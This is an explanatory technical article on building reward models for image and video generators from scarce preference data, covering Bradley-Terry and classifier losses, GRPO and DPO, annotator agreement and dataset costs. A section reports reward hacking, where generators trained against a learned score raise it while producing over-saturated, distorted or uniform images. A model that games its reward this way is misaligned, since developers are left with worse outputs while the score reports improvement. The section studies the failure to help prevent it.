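# Training reward models for image and video generation from limited preference data

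## What a reward model for images and video does and how it is usually trained

A text-to-image or text-to-video generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture or a clip. A reward model is a second network that takes the output, usually with the prompt, and gives it a single number meant to track how people would judge it. Developers use that number to pick the best of several outputs, or to train the generator to produce outputs that score higher. People could score the outputs, but not fast enough for training. For example, in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) scored 1,152 new images at every training step (24 for each of 48 prompts) and trained some of their models for 150 steps.

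The reward model still has to learn from people, usually from hundreds of thousands of human comparisons or more. Much recent work tries to use fewer. Knowing what the comparisons do helps a builder decide which ones to leave out.

Most current image generators start with random noise and refine it step by step, so different noise gives different images for the same prompt. Given the prompt "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door", a generator might produce image A, with a red bicycle and a blue door in flat grey light, and image B, with beautiful evening light but a blue bicycle. A reward model might score A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. Someone who cares more about the light than the bicycle's colour would prefer B, but a single score doesn't show this trade-off. Annotators for *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind an open reward model of that name, weighed aesthetics, fit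 to the prompt and overall coherence in one choice.

Developers usually start with a backbone, a pretrained network that already turns images and text into useful features, and add a small head that maps those features to one number. *ImageReward* (2023) used BLIP, an early image-and-text network, and froze some of its layers because the model overfitted quickly. HPSv3 uses a vision-language model as its backbone, which is a pretrained model that takes images or video with text and answers in text. Ban and colleagues added a single linear layer to a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters.

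Video reward models are much like image reward models, except that the newer ones often give each clip several scores, as *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) describes. A training run needs a single score, so *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) adds the scores for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment using fixed weights.

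### Uses of the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, which does not change the generator. The developer generates N images for a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest reward. The drawback is that every image delivered requires N generations.

The other common uses change the generator's weights. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, compared several of them on equal terms: the same number of images per prompt, the same reward, and only the update rule different. Supervised fine-tuning on selected samples takes the highest-scoring image in each group and trains the generator to reproduce it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes the highest-scoring image as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and makes the first more probable relative to the second. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning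 method that came over from language models, uses every image in the group. It gives image i an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where rᵢ is the image's reward, m is the mean reward of the group and s is the group's standard deviation. Suppose four bicycle images score 1.2, 0.4, 0.9 and −0.1. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so the advantages are roughly 1.21, −0.40, 0.61 and −1.41. Training then makes the refinement steps that led to the first and third images more probable and the steps behind the other two less so. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, used the same formula for both images and video, with one advantage for all the steps that produced an output.

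Dividing by s makes the advantages in a group of near-identical images whose scores differ by 0.01 as large as those in a group whose scores differ by 1, so noise in the reward model can be mistaken for real differences in quality. Ban and colleagues, who use a related method, divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead, which keeps small differences small.

GRPO performed best in Liu and colleagues' comparison. DPO came second, provided that its pairs came from a regularly refreshed copy of the generator rather than the original. Xue and colleagues report a wider gap. With HPS-v2.1, a predecessor of HPSv3, as the reward, DPO raised Stable Diffusion's average score from 0.239 to 0.241, while their GRPO variant raised it to 0.365. Both teams were presenting a GRPO method, and both measured success largely by the reward being optimised. Their comparisons are therefore good evidence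 that GRPO raises the score more, but they don't establish whether the pictures improve as much. *Lens* (2026) notes that DPO has the advantage of being relatively simple and stable.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

People often judge images more reliably by comparing them than by giving each one an absolute score, according to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026). The standard training data for a reward model therefore consists of preference pairs, each containing two outputs for the same prompt and a label for the one that a person preferred.

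The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects such labels to scores. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of the two images. The probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

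loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

With the bicycle scores, the difference is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. That gives σ(0.8) = 0.69, so the reward model predicts that about 69 people in 100 would prefer image A. If the annotator preferred A, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the annotator preferred B, which the model gave a probability of only 0.31, the loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs by raising the preferred image's score and lowering the rejected image's score. The adjustment is large when the model ranks a pair wrongly and becomes small once the preferred image scores much higher than the other.

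Adding 5 to both scores gives the images 6.2 and 5.4. The difference is still 0.8, so the probability and the loss don't change. As Lambert (2026) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, "Only differences in scores matter", so a Bradley-Terry reward model learns whether one image is better than another, not whether either is good.

The loss also allows a different constant for each prompt. Both images in an ordinary preference pair share a prompt, so a reward model could add 5 to every bicycle picture and subtract 3 from every landscape without changing the training loss. A bicycle picture that scores 1.2 is therefore not necessarily better than a landscape that scores 0.9. In practice one network scores all prompts, which probably keeps the offsets from drifting very far, but the loss doesn't enforce this. The offsets don't affect best-of-N selection, DPO or GRPO, because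 each compares outputs for the same prompt (GRPO removes the offset by subtracting the group mean). But Xue and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for images that score above a fixed threshold and 0 for the rest, and with a rule like that the offset determines which prompts can ever earn a 1.

DPO itself rests on this cancellation. Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, set out the derivation for image generators. It starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning here: raise the expected reward, minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the generator's output distribution has moved from that of the original. The ideal generator for that goal has a known form. It makes each image x, for a prompt c, with probability

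p(x | c) = p₀(x | c) · exp(r(x, c) / β) / Z(c)

where p₀ is the original generator and Z(c) is whatever makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, c) = β log(p(x | c) / p₀(x | c)) + β log Z(c). Z(c) is hopeless to compute, since it runs over every possible image, but it depends only on the prompt. Put this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss, and Z(c) drops out of the difference. What remains is a loss on the generator's own probabilities:

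loss = −log σ(β log(p(x₊ | c) / p₀(x₊ | c)) − β log(p(x₋ | c) / p₀(x₋ | c)))

with x₊ the preferred image and x₋ the rejected one. DPO can therefore run directly on human preference pairs with no reward model at all. A reward model comes in when the developer wants pairs that no person has labelled, as in the Flow-GRPO comparison.

The plain loss treats every label as correct, although annotators disagree and make mistakes. To reduce this problem, the head in Ma and colleagues' HPSv3 predicts a mean and a spread for each image's score instead of a single value, and the preference probability is averaged over the two images' score distributions. The loss still depends on how the two images compare.

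### Absolute labels on single outputs

A reward model can also learn from outputs one at a time. A single-output classifier sees one image with its prompt and a label y, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad. Its raw score, or logit, serves as the reward s, and σ(s) is the predicted probability that the image is good. The standard loss is binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[y log σ(s) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(s))].

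Only one of the two terms is active for each image, depending on its label. Suppose an annotator passes image A and fails image B, the blue bicycle. With scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the losses are 0.26 for A and 0.91 for B. The loss on B is higher because σ(0.4) is 0.60, so the classifier wrongly considers B more likely to pass than fail. Adding 5 to both scores now changes the losses, to almost zero for A and 5.4 for B. A score of zero means that the classifier is undecided, and each label constrains its image's score without reference to any other image.

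Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, which takes two inputs and a relative label, binary cross-entropy takes one input and an absolute label. Lambert describes using binary cross-entropy for language models that check answers, where each sample has its own label and a second answer to the same question isn't needed. These labels are easier to collect, but they don't show which of two good images is better, so any ranking among good images has to come from the classifier's confidence.

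### Scores and written judgements

The reward models described so far are discriminative, meaning they take an image and a prompt and output a number. A generative reward model is a vision-language model that writes its judgement as text, for example a short critique followed by a score or a verdict. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built one of each in *Omni-Reward*. They trained the discriminative model on 317,000 preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. It performed well, but they object that its scoring lacks transparency because it gives no reason for the number. The generative model writes a critique first, and they trained it by reinforcement learning on only 3% of the same data.

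Whether generative judges or ordinary reward models perform better depends on the benchmark. Generative judges tend to trail on the benchmarks that Lambert surveys, most of which concern text. Jin and colleagues found roughly the reverse on a benchmark where every comparison came with a written criterion. General-purpose models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 66.5%, outperformed existing purpose-built multimodal reward models. Most of the purpose-built models had learned one fixed notion of quality, while the benchmark's criterion varied between comparisons, which helps explain the difference.

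A vision-language model can also provide a reward without a separate scoring head. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked such a model whether an image was a good image of the prompt, and used the probability of the answer "Yes" as the reward. Although the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL can recognize what is in a picture, without preference training it agreed with people on only 56.6% of the comparisons in ImageReward's test set, compared with 50% for guessing and 66.8% for HPSv3. Su and colleagues then trained the "Yes" probability of a smaller model with the Bradley-Terry loss, but it was still 2 percentage points behind an ordinary head.

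Written scores are also coarse, which causes a practical problem. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) ran reward models on 202 pairs of images, each with one intact image and one with visible defects. UnifiedReward, a vision-language model fine-tuned to give scores, gave both images the same score in 92 of the pairs. HPS, an earlier model in the HPSv3 line with a continuous score, never gave two paired images the same score. In GRPO, when all the images in a group have the same score, their advantages are all zero and the generator learns nothing from that group.

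### Reward hacking

Any reward model only approximates human judgement, and training a generator against it pushes the generator towards outputs where its scores differ from people's judgements. A generator is reward hacking when its reward rises but people judge its outputs to be no better, and often worse.

Hong and colleagues trained an open generator, Janus-Pro, on the HPS score alone. HPS favours vivid images, which reflects people's taste up to a point. But the colours became over-saturated and unrealistic, and the HPS score rose while the generator got worse at putting the right objects in the right places. The red bicycle would come out neon against a glowing door and score higher than image A. Hong and colleagues also saw warped and duplicated objects under every reward they tried. The likely reason is that training doesn't discourage defects the reward model can't detect. HPS, for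 example, scored the intact image higher in only 108 of their 202 pairs, barely better than chance.

The problem persists even with a lot of data. Ban and colleagues trained their reward model on about 5 million votes, but when they optimised the generator FLUX.2-dev against it, the reward kept rising while actual quality levelled off and then declined. The best checkpoint from training on this reward alone won only 50.7% of comparisons with the original generator. For a second generator, Ideogram-4, the figure was 26.6%, even with an extra reward for legible text. Another AI model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, judged these comparisons, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but it is hard to attribute a result so far below half to the judge's errors. Best-of-N selection is probably less prone to this problem, at least for modest N, because it can only choose among images the generator already makes.

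Reward hacking can also reduce variety while each image still looks fine. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore, another reward model built from human comparisons, without the KL penalty, image quality held up but different starting noise produced nearly the same picture. Adding the penalty preserved variety but made training take longer. Xue and colleagues dropped the penalty by default because they saw little difference in performance without it. The two findings may well be compatible, because a reward model scores one image at a time, and averaging those scores can't show whether the images all look alike.

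## Why preference datasets for visual reward models are large

*ImageReward*, released in April 2023, used 136,892 human comparisons to train its reward model. A little over two years later, *HPSv3* collected 1.17 million. The newest dataset in the same line has only about 212,000. Some of this labelling compensates for avoidable problems, and some goes toward problems that more labels don't solve.

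### Who labelled the images

*ImageReward* used 10,000 prompts written by real users, with four to nine generated images for each, and hired annotators through a professional labelling company. The annotators rated every image from 1 to 7 for fit to the prompt, fidelity and overall quality, ticked boxes for defects such as malformed bodies, and then ranked the images for each prompt. After two months, 8,878 prompts had valid rankings. The annotators earned market wages, but the paper doesn't report the total paid.

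A ranking of k images contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so an annotator who ranks nine images supplies 36 comparisons. Rankings turned 8,878 prompts into 136,892 comparisons in this way. For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) had one annotator rank each of 107,515 groups of four images. Each group gave six pairs, which made 645,090 training comparisons. For the test set, ten different annotators ranked each of 400 larger groups, which added 153,000. The total of 798,090 comparisons covers 433,760 images, though the paper's abstract describes these as 433,760 pairs of images.

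The six pairs from a ranking of four images carry less information than six separate judgements could. Four images have only 24 possible orders, so ranking them yields at most log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits. Ranking nine images yields at most 18.5 bits, compared with up to 36 from separate judgements of all 36 pairs. The number of rankings is therefore a better measure of a label budget than the number of pairs, and hours of labelling are better still. Wu and colleagues employed 50 labellers at 20 yuan an hour (just under three US dollars) and 7 checkers at 25 yuan, over about eleven weeks, but give no total hours.

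Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, relied on volunteers instead of paid annotators. They built a web app in which a user writes a prompt, sees two images and picks one or declares a tie. A new image then replaces the rejected one. The app gathered 968,965 choices from 6,394 users. They trained their reward model, PickScore, on an earlier, filtered set of 583,747 choices. A later release of the dataset has 851,293 pairs across 58,960 prompts, according to *FestDPO* (2026).

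For HPDv3, the dataset behind HPSv3, Ma and colleagues combined outputs from 16 generators with about 58,000 real photographs, and added choices that Midjourney users had already made on Discord. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each of the other pairs, and to qualify, each annotator had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Only pairs with more than 95% annotator confidence were used for training. Data from the three older datasets brought the final training set to 1.52 million pairs.

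The HPDv3 paper doesn't report what the annotation cost, but it can be estimated roughly. About 652,000 of the training pairs came from HPDv3's own comparisons, and nine votes on each makes 5.9 million judgements. Annotators took about 6 and 10 seconds on average for two sample pairs in the paper. At that pace, the judgements would take between 9,000 and 16,000 hours and cost very roughly 200,000 to 300,000 yuan at the wage Wu and colleagues paid, not counting the discarded pairs.

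*HPSv3++* (2026) describes a smaller dataset, built by generating six images for each of 185,000 prompts with Qwen-Image, a recent generator. Annotators picked the best and worst of the six for fit to the prompt, then for aesthetics, and each best-worst choice became one pair. Cleaning cut the 309,000 raw pairs to 212,000, mainly by dropping those where both a vision-language model and HPSv3 disagreed with the annotator. The new reward model started from HPSv3, so it also benefits from the earlier 1.5 million pairs.

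| Dataset | Year | Images | Comparisons | Comparisons per image | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 2023 | 50,000 | 136,892 | 2.7 | Hired annotators |
| Pick-a-Pic, as used for PickScore | 2023 | 638,000 | 583,747 | 0.9 | Users of a web app |
| HPDv2 | 2023 | 433,760 | 798,090 | 1.8 | Contractors |
| HPDv3 | 2025 | 1.08 million | 1.17 million | 1.1 | Screened annotators and Midjourney users |
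| HPDv3++ | 2026 | 1.1 million | 212,000 | 0.2 | Annotators, with automatic filtering |

### Few comparisons for each image

The Bradley-Terry model works well when each player is compared many times. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give the example of Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two language models. It had more than 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, so each model appeared in over 26,000 comparisons on average. That is enough data to estimate a separate score for each model directly.

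Estimating a separate score for each of N items from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, for much the same reason that sorting N items does. The best known methods need on the order of N log³ N. In reward modelling, each output often appears in just one pair, so N outputs get N/2 comparisons. For a million images, that is 500,000 comparisons, while N log₂ N is about 20 million, or 20 per image. Most of the image datasets have somewhat more than N/2 comparisons, but none comes near 20 per image.

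For this reason, a reward model doesn't learn a separate score for each image. It computes scores from features, so what it learns from one image carries over to similar ones. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of the features Ψ that the backbone extracts from the image and prompt:

P(A over B) = σ(w · (Ψ(A) − Ψ(B))).

This is logistic regression on the difference between two sets of features. The unknowns are now the weights w, whose number doesn't depend on the number of images. The model can also score an image that nobody has compared with another image.

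Sun and colleagues prove that a neural-network version converges too. Up to logarithmic factors, the error in its predicted preference probabilities shrinks as n^(−s/(s + d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features and s is larger when the true reward is smoother. With s = 2 and d = 10, halving the error takes 64 times as many comparisons. With the 4,096 features of HPSv3++'s backbone and the same s, it takes 2^2049 times as many. The theorem guarantees that enough data will work, but it doesn't explain why a few hundred thousand pairs already do. This is probably because pretraining has arranged the features so that image quality depends on them in a fairly simple way.

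If so, a better backbone should reduce the need for extra labels. Ma and colleagues trained three backbones under the same conditions and measured pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out human comparisons that a reward model orders as people did. On HPDv3's test pairs, CLIP (an older image-and-text network) reached 63.5%, a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model reached 66.3%, and a 7-billion-parameter one reached 76.9%.

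The model also has to handle prompts it has never seen, so a pair for a new prompt probably teaches it more than another pair for a prompt already in the dataset. Wu and colleagues found that 4.7% of the distinct prompts in Pick-a-Pic recur more than 50 times and account for 34.9% of its comparisons. Kirstain and colleagues gave pairs with common prompts less weight in training to limit overfitting.

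### Wrong labels on close pairs

Annotators make more mistakes when two images are nearly as good as each other. Sun and colleagues assume that an annotator picks the truly better output with probability σ(β|r₁ − r₂|), where r₁ and r₂ are the true scores and β is the annotator's skill. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and at very high β it is always right. The expected share of correct labels is then

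Q = E[σ(β|r₁ − r₂|)],

where E is the average over pairs drawn for the same prompt. If the scores follow a normal distribution, Q depends only on skill squared times score variance. The paper gives 67.5% correct labels when that product is 1, 77.8% when it is 4 and 84.3% when it is 10. These figures hold if "variance" means the variance of the difference r₁ − r₂. If it means the variance of a single output's score, which is how the paper defines it, the same formula gives about 72.5%, 82.8% and 88.3%.

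On either reading, doubling the annotators' skill has the same effect as doubling the spread of the scores, so someone who can't find better annotators can choose pairs with larger differences instead. This considerably reduces the number of labels needed. For a given precision, that number is roughly proportional to 1/(2q − 1)², where q is the share of labels that are correct and the errors are random. Labels that are 67.5% correct require about eight times as many as perfect annotators would, and labels that are 84.3% correct require about twice as many.

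Image annotators behave much as the formula predicts. In HPDv2's test set, two people agreed on 93.1% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the much weaker GLIDE, but on only 65.2% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and version 1.4.

Pairs with the widest gaps in quality aren't necessarily the best. If everyone prefers one image, the label is reliable but gives little idea of how far apart the two scores should be. Sun and colleagues' error bound for score differences has a factor of p(1 − p) in the denominator, where p is the preference probability, so the bound grows without limit as p approaches 1. They recommend pairs that are fairly close in reward. Comparing a strong generator's output with a weak one's is also a different task from the one a reward model performs in best-of-N selection or GRPO, which is to distinguish between several outputs of a single generator.

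The best-and-worst design in *HPSv3++* is a sensible compromise. All six images come from one generator, but if their scores are normally distributed, the best and worst are about 2.5 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.1 for two images picked at random. Annotators sometimes misidentify the best and worst, so the real advantage is somewhat smaller.

Published agreement rates vary a good deal:

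- In *ImageReward*, two annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs, and two of the researchers on 71.2%.
- In HPDv2, two annotators agreed on 78.1%. The test set contains many pairs of unequal generators, which raises the figure.
- Ma and colleagues report an average "convergence" of 76.5% for HPDv3 and 59.9% for HPDv2. The second number is so far from 78.1% that they must be measuring something else, so the 76.5% isn't comparable with the other rates.
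- For Pick-a-Pic, Kirstain and colleagues asked friends and colleagues to predict the original users' choices. They scored 68.0%, where guessing scores 56.8% because ties earn half a point.

A reward model can match individual labels more often than two annotators agree with each other. If each label is right with probability q, two people are both right or both wrong with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 65.3% therefore implies q ≈ 78% if all pairs are equally hard, but an average of only 65.3% if some pairs are obvious and the rest are labeled at random. A reward model that always picked the better image would thus match between 65% and 78% of individual labels in ImageReward. PickScore, at 70.5%, predicted the users' choices better than the human annotators did.

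### One choice for several reasons

Suppose a prompt asks for a red bicycle, and an annotator prefers an image of a blue bicycle in evening light to one of a red bicycle. The one-bit label fits equally well with evening light being good, blue bicycles being good, or the prompt not mattering. Only other pairs can distinguish between these explanations, and they have to include attractive images that miss the prompt and dull ones that follow it.

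Instructions to annotators differ on how to weigh an image's quality against its fit to the prompt. Wu and colleagues told annotators to rank an attractive image above a badly distorted one even if the distorted one fits the prompt better, and to go by fit to the prompt when two images are about equally appealing. In *ImageReward*, fidelity and harmlessness usually came before fit to the prompt, unless one image matched the text clearly better and was only slightly worse otherwise. Ma and colleagues set no fixed standard. Pick-a-Pic's users had no rules, but they knew what image they had wanted. HPSv3's training mix contains pairs from all four sources, so two labels can contradict each other even when both annotators followed their instructions.

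Separate labels for prompt adherence and aesthetics reduce ambiguity about which quality decided an annotator's choice. In *HPSv3++*, annotators choose the image that follows the prompt best and, independently, the one that looks best. This takes more work per prompt, and each label still combines several qualities. For example, "aesthetics" includes lighting, composition and broken anatomy.

Some disagreement also comes from differences in taste. Wu and colleagues admit that they usually can't tell annotation noise from differing aesthetic standards. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) allows for differing tastes by fitting separate rewards to the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most pairs. A general reward model has to average over people with different tastes, and its predictions may be wrong for many of them even if every label is sincere.

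### Old pairs and new generators

Preference pairs also become outdated as newer generators appear. HPDv2's images come from generators no newer than Stable Diffusion 2.0, and Pick-a-Pic's come from Stable Diffusion models of about the same period. Ma and colleagues trained the HPSv3 architecture on each older dataset separately and tested it on HPDv3, which includes newer generators. Accuracy was 63.4% after training on ImageReward, 64.9% after Pick-a-Pic and 66.6% after HPDv2, compared with 76.9% after training on the full mix. Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2 each have more than four times as many pairs as ImageReward, but accuracy was only 1.5 points higher with Pick-a-Pic and 3.2 points higher with HPDv2.

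Age can't explain the whole gap of about ten points, because the full mix had other advantages. HPDv3's training and test pairs share annotators and instructions, and both contain real photographs. Still, the older datasets clearly could not replace pairs like those in the test.

HPSv3 later had the same problem. On the Qwen-Image pairs in *HPSv3++*, it scored 74.5% for aesthetics and 73.3% for fit to the prompt. After a first stage of training on 191,000 new pairs with a newer backbone, it scored 74.7% and 79.8%. With the newer backbone alone, it scored only about 67% on both. The new pairs therefore appear to have helped with both, although the gain over the original HPSv3 was mainly in fit to the prompt. HPSv3 was also one of the two automatic judges in the filtering, which probably removed some of its own mistakes from the test set and raised its score.

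Generators change during reinforcement learning as well. HPSv3++ reports that the spread of HPSv3's scores within a group of images fell from 1.07 to 0.82 during training, and interprets this as a sign that the reward model was becoming less able to tell the images apart. But the images were also becoming more alike, which may explain part of the drop.

### What more labels can fix

More labels help with sparse comparisons, but the returns diminish quickly. *ImageReward* reports accuracies of 63.1%, 63.2%, 64.7% and 65.1% after training on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 prompts. On the same test set, the much larger HPSv3 architecture reached 65.5% with ImageReward's pairs alone and 66.8% with the full 1.52 million, a gain of 1.3 points from eleven times as much data. Given ImageReward's agreement rate, 66.8% could be close to the best possible accuracy or more than ten points below it, so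 this test can't show how much room for improvement remained.

Random mistakes average out too, and it matters how a builder divides the votes among pairs. If annotators are right 77.8% of the time, nine votes on one pair give a majority label that is right about 97% of the time. By the rule of thumb above, nine different pairs with one vote each carry about three times as much information for training. Repeated votes make more sense in a test set, where wrong labels lower the measured accuracy of a good reward model. Wu and colleagues did this, with one annotator per training group and ten per test group.

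Extra labels don't fix errors that all the annotators share. If the instructions rank beauty above matching the prompt, a model trained on another million pairs will learn that same preference more precisely. Averaging over more people gives a better estimate of average taste, which doesn't help a studio that wants a particular look. In these cases, asking about each quality separately, or collecting labels from the people whose taste matters, would help more than a larger dataset of the same kind.

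Even a large preference dataset becomes outdated. Someone who adopts a new generator needs some labels on that generator's own outputs, and will need more when the generator changes again. This recurring cost is a stronger reason to look for cheaper supervision than the one-off cost of the first dataset.

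## Classifying single outputs instead of comparing pairs

Labelling each new generator's outputs would be easier if the labels didn't have to come in pairs. Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry loss is sufficient but not necessary for training a reward model, and that an ordinary classifier that takes one output at a time can also serve as one. Their argument is about language models but doesn't depend on the output being text. Their experiments, however, used only text and simulated annotators.

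### Getting the order right

Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores. If four images of the red bicycle score 1.2, 0.4, 0.9 and −0.1, doubling every score or replacing each score r with e^(4r) still leaves the first image with the highest score. Any strictly increasing transformation preserves the order, so a reward model that learns such a transformation of the true reward selects as well as one that learns the reward itself.

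Transforming the scores without changing their order also doesn't affect DPO if the developer builds its pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs. It does affect GRPO, whose advantages depend on the gaps between scores. The e^(4r) transformation changes the third image's advantage from 0.61 to −0.09, so training would make that image slightly less probable instead of more. Sun and colleagues' argument therefore applies fully to selection but only partly to GRPO.

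They call a reward model order consistent if it ranks any two outputs as the true reward does. With r for the true reward and r̂ for the model's score, the condition for outputs a and b is

(r̂(a) − r̂(b)) · (r(a) − r(b)) > 0.

Nobody can observe r, so in practice the model has to match the annotators' choices. The loss to minimise is

L = P(the model orders a pair differently from the annotator),

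which is one minus pairwise accuracy. Matching noisy labels still leads towards the true order, provided that annotators do better than chance on every pair. If they pick the better of two images 70% of the time, a model that ranks the pair correctly disagrees with 30% of the labels, and a model that ranks it wrongly disagrees with 70%.

Sun and colleagues also prove that a model with a low enough loss mostly agrees with the true reward. This result is of little practical use for images because it applies only if the model disagrees with fewer than 15% of the labels, and even HPSv3 disagrees with about a third of those in ImageReward's test set.

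A Bradley-Terry model is trained both to rank outputs and to predict how often people will prefer one to another, which requires an extra assumption about annotators. Suppose each annotator judges an output by its true reward plus a personal bias. If the difference between an annotator's biases for two outputs follows a logistic distribution, the preference probabilities have the Bradley-Terry form. If it follows a normal distribution, they have the form of Thurstone's 1927 model. In both cases the better output wins more than half the time, so the choice of distribution matters less to someone who only needs the order.

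### Splitting the pairs

Sun and colleagues train the classifier by splitting up each preference pair. They label the preferred output 1 and the rejected output 0, and give the classifier no information about which outputs were paired. A thousand pairs become two thousand labelled examples for training with binary cross-entropy.

It isn't obvious that this should produce a good ranking, since the classifier never compares anything. The link is a simple bound. Say that the classifier calls an output good if its logit is above zero and bad otherwise. If it classifies both members of a pair correctly, the preferred output scores above zero and the rejected one doesn't, so the pair is in the right order. A pair can only be misordered if the classifier gets at least one of its two members wrong. Hence

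P(pair misordered) ≤ P(preferred output misclassified) + P(rejected output misclassified).

A classifier that is wrong about 10% of the preferred outputs and 10% of the rejected ones misorders at most 20% of the pairs. Sun and colleagues' paper and its conference version, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), both print this inequality with the probabilities of agreement in place of the errors. Sun and colleagues clearly meant the errors, because minimising the printed quantity would make the classifier worse.

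A similar relation holds between the two training losses. Write s₊ for the logit of the preferred output and s₋ for that of the rejected one. The classifier's loss on the pair is

−log σ(s₊) − log(1 − σ(s₋)) = log(1 + e^(−s₊) + e^(s₋) + e^(s₋ − s₊)),

while the Bradley-Terry loss is log(1 + e^(s₋ − s₊)). The classifier's loss contains two extra positive terms, so it is always the larger of the two, and pushing it down pushes down a ceiling on the Bradley-Terry loss. For the earlier pair of bicycle images, with scores of 1.2 and 0.4 and the first one preferred, the losses are 1.18 and 0.37.

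The bicycle pair also shows that the bound works in only one direction, so poor classification accuracy doesn't imply poor ranking. The classifier misclassifies the rejected image by giving it a positive score, but it still scores the preferred image higher.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) gives a similar result for numerical scores. The error in the predicted difference between two outputs' scores can't exceed the sum of the errors in the individual scores, so a model with a small mean squared error on single outputs also has a small expected error on pairs. Measuring these errors requires true scores, whereas the classifier needs only labels of 1 and 0.

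### What the classifier learns

Binary cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probability equals the actual share of 1s. An output gets a 1 when it wins its comparison, so the classifier learns each output's chance of winning against the rivals it met. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, that chance for output i is

P(i wins) = average over its rivals j of σ(rᵢ − rⱼ),

and the classifier's score is the logit of this win rate.

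Suppose three outputs for one prompt have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and annotators compare each with the other two many times. The output with reward 0 wins 27% of its comparisons with the middle output and 12% with the best one, for an overall win rate of 0.19. The middle output's win rate is 0.50 and the best one's is 0.81. The logits of these win rates are −1.42, 0 and 1.42, which keeps the order but widens the gaps from 1 to 1.42. If each output had also been compared with an equally good one, the win rates would have been 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70, and the logit gaps 0.87. The spacing depends partly on which outputs are compared. This is harmless for best-of-N selection but can distort GRPO's advantages.

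The same example shows how loose the error bound can be. The middle output wins half the time, so whichever class a classifier assigns it is wrong half the time. Even the best possible classifier therefore disagrees with 30% of the labels on single outputs, and the bound then allows it to misorder 59% of pairs, which is worse than chance. Yet this classifier orders the outputs correctly. It disagrees with only 22% of the comparisons, and in each of those the annotator was wrong.

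Win rates rank outputs in the same order as their rewards whenever the outputs are compared with the same set of rivals, because σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) rises with rᵢ for every rival j. Sun and colleagues also prove that the classifier's score is at least rᵢ − C, where C is the logarithm of the average of e^(rⱼ) over the rivals. This lower bound doesn't guarantee the order by itself, since a weak output's score could be far above it.

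With only one or two comparisons per output, a very good image that happens to be paired with a better one gets a 0. Like a Bradley-Terry model, the classifier has to average out such errors over similar images, which works if the pairing is random but not if it is systematic. An output with reward 2 that is only compared with outputs of reward 3 wins 27% of the time, while an output with reward 1 that is only compared with outputs of reward 0 wins 73%. This could easily happen if annotators compare a new generator only with strong competitors and an old one only with weak ones. The Bradley-Terry loss, unlike the classifier's, accounts for the strength of the competing output, so it can recover the right order if other comparisons link the two groups.

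### Scores for different prompts

Ordinary preference data has this kind of systematic pairing because annotators only compare pictures made for the same prompt. Suppose a generator is good at bicycles and bad at hands. Two of its bicycle pictures have true rewards of 5 and 6, and two of its hand pictures have true rewards of 0 and 1. The weaker bicycle picture is only compared with the better one and wins 27% of the time, while the better hand picture is only compared with the weaker one and wins 73% of the time. The classifier therefore scores the better hand picture above the weaker bicycle picture, even though the bicycle picture has a much higher true reward. It still ranks the pictures within each prompt correctly.

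The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the order between prompts either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes a proof that the loss leaves each prompt's offset undetermined. The classifier's labels, by contrast, pull the average score for every prompt towards zero.

The reversal does no direct harm to methods that compare outputs only within a prompt, such as best-of-N selection. It matters when someone compares scores between prompts, for example to:

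- filter a training set with a single cut-off
- find the prompts on which a generator fails
- reward every image above a fixed threshold, as Xue and colleagues tried

If a classifier is trained on split pairs, a logit of zero means that an output wins half its comparisons. About half the outputs for any prompt will fall below zero, however good they all are, so zero doesn't separate good outputs from bad ones. Labels that judge each output against a fixed standard avoid this problem.

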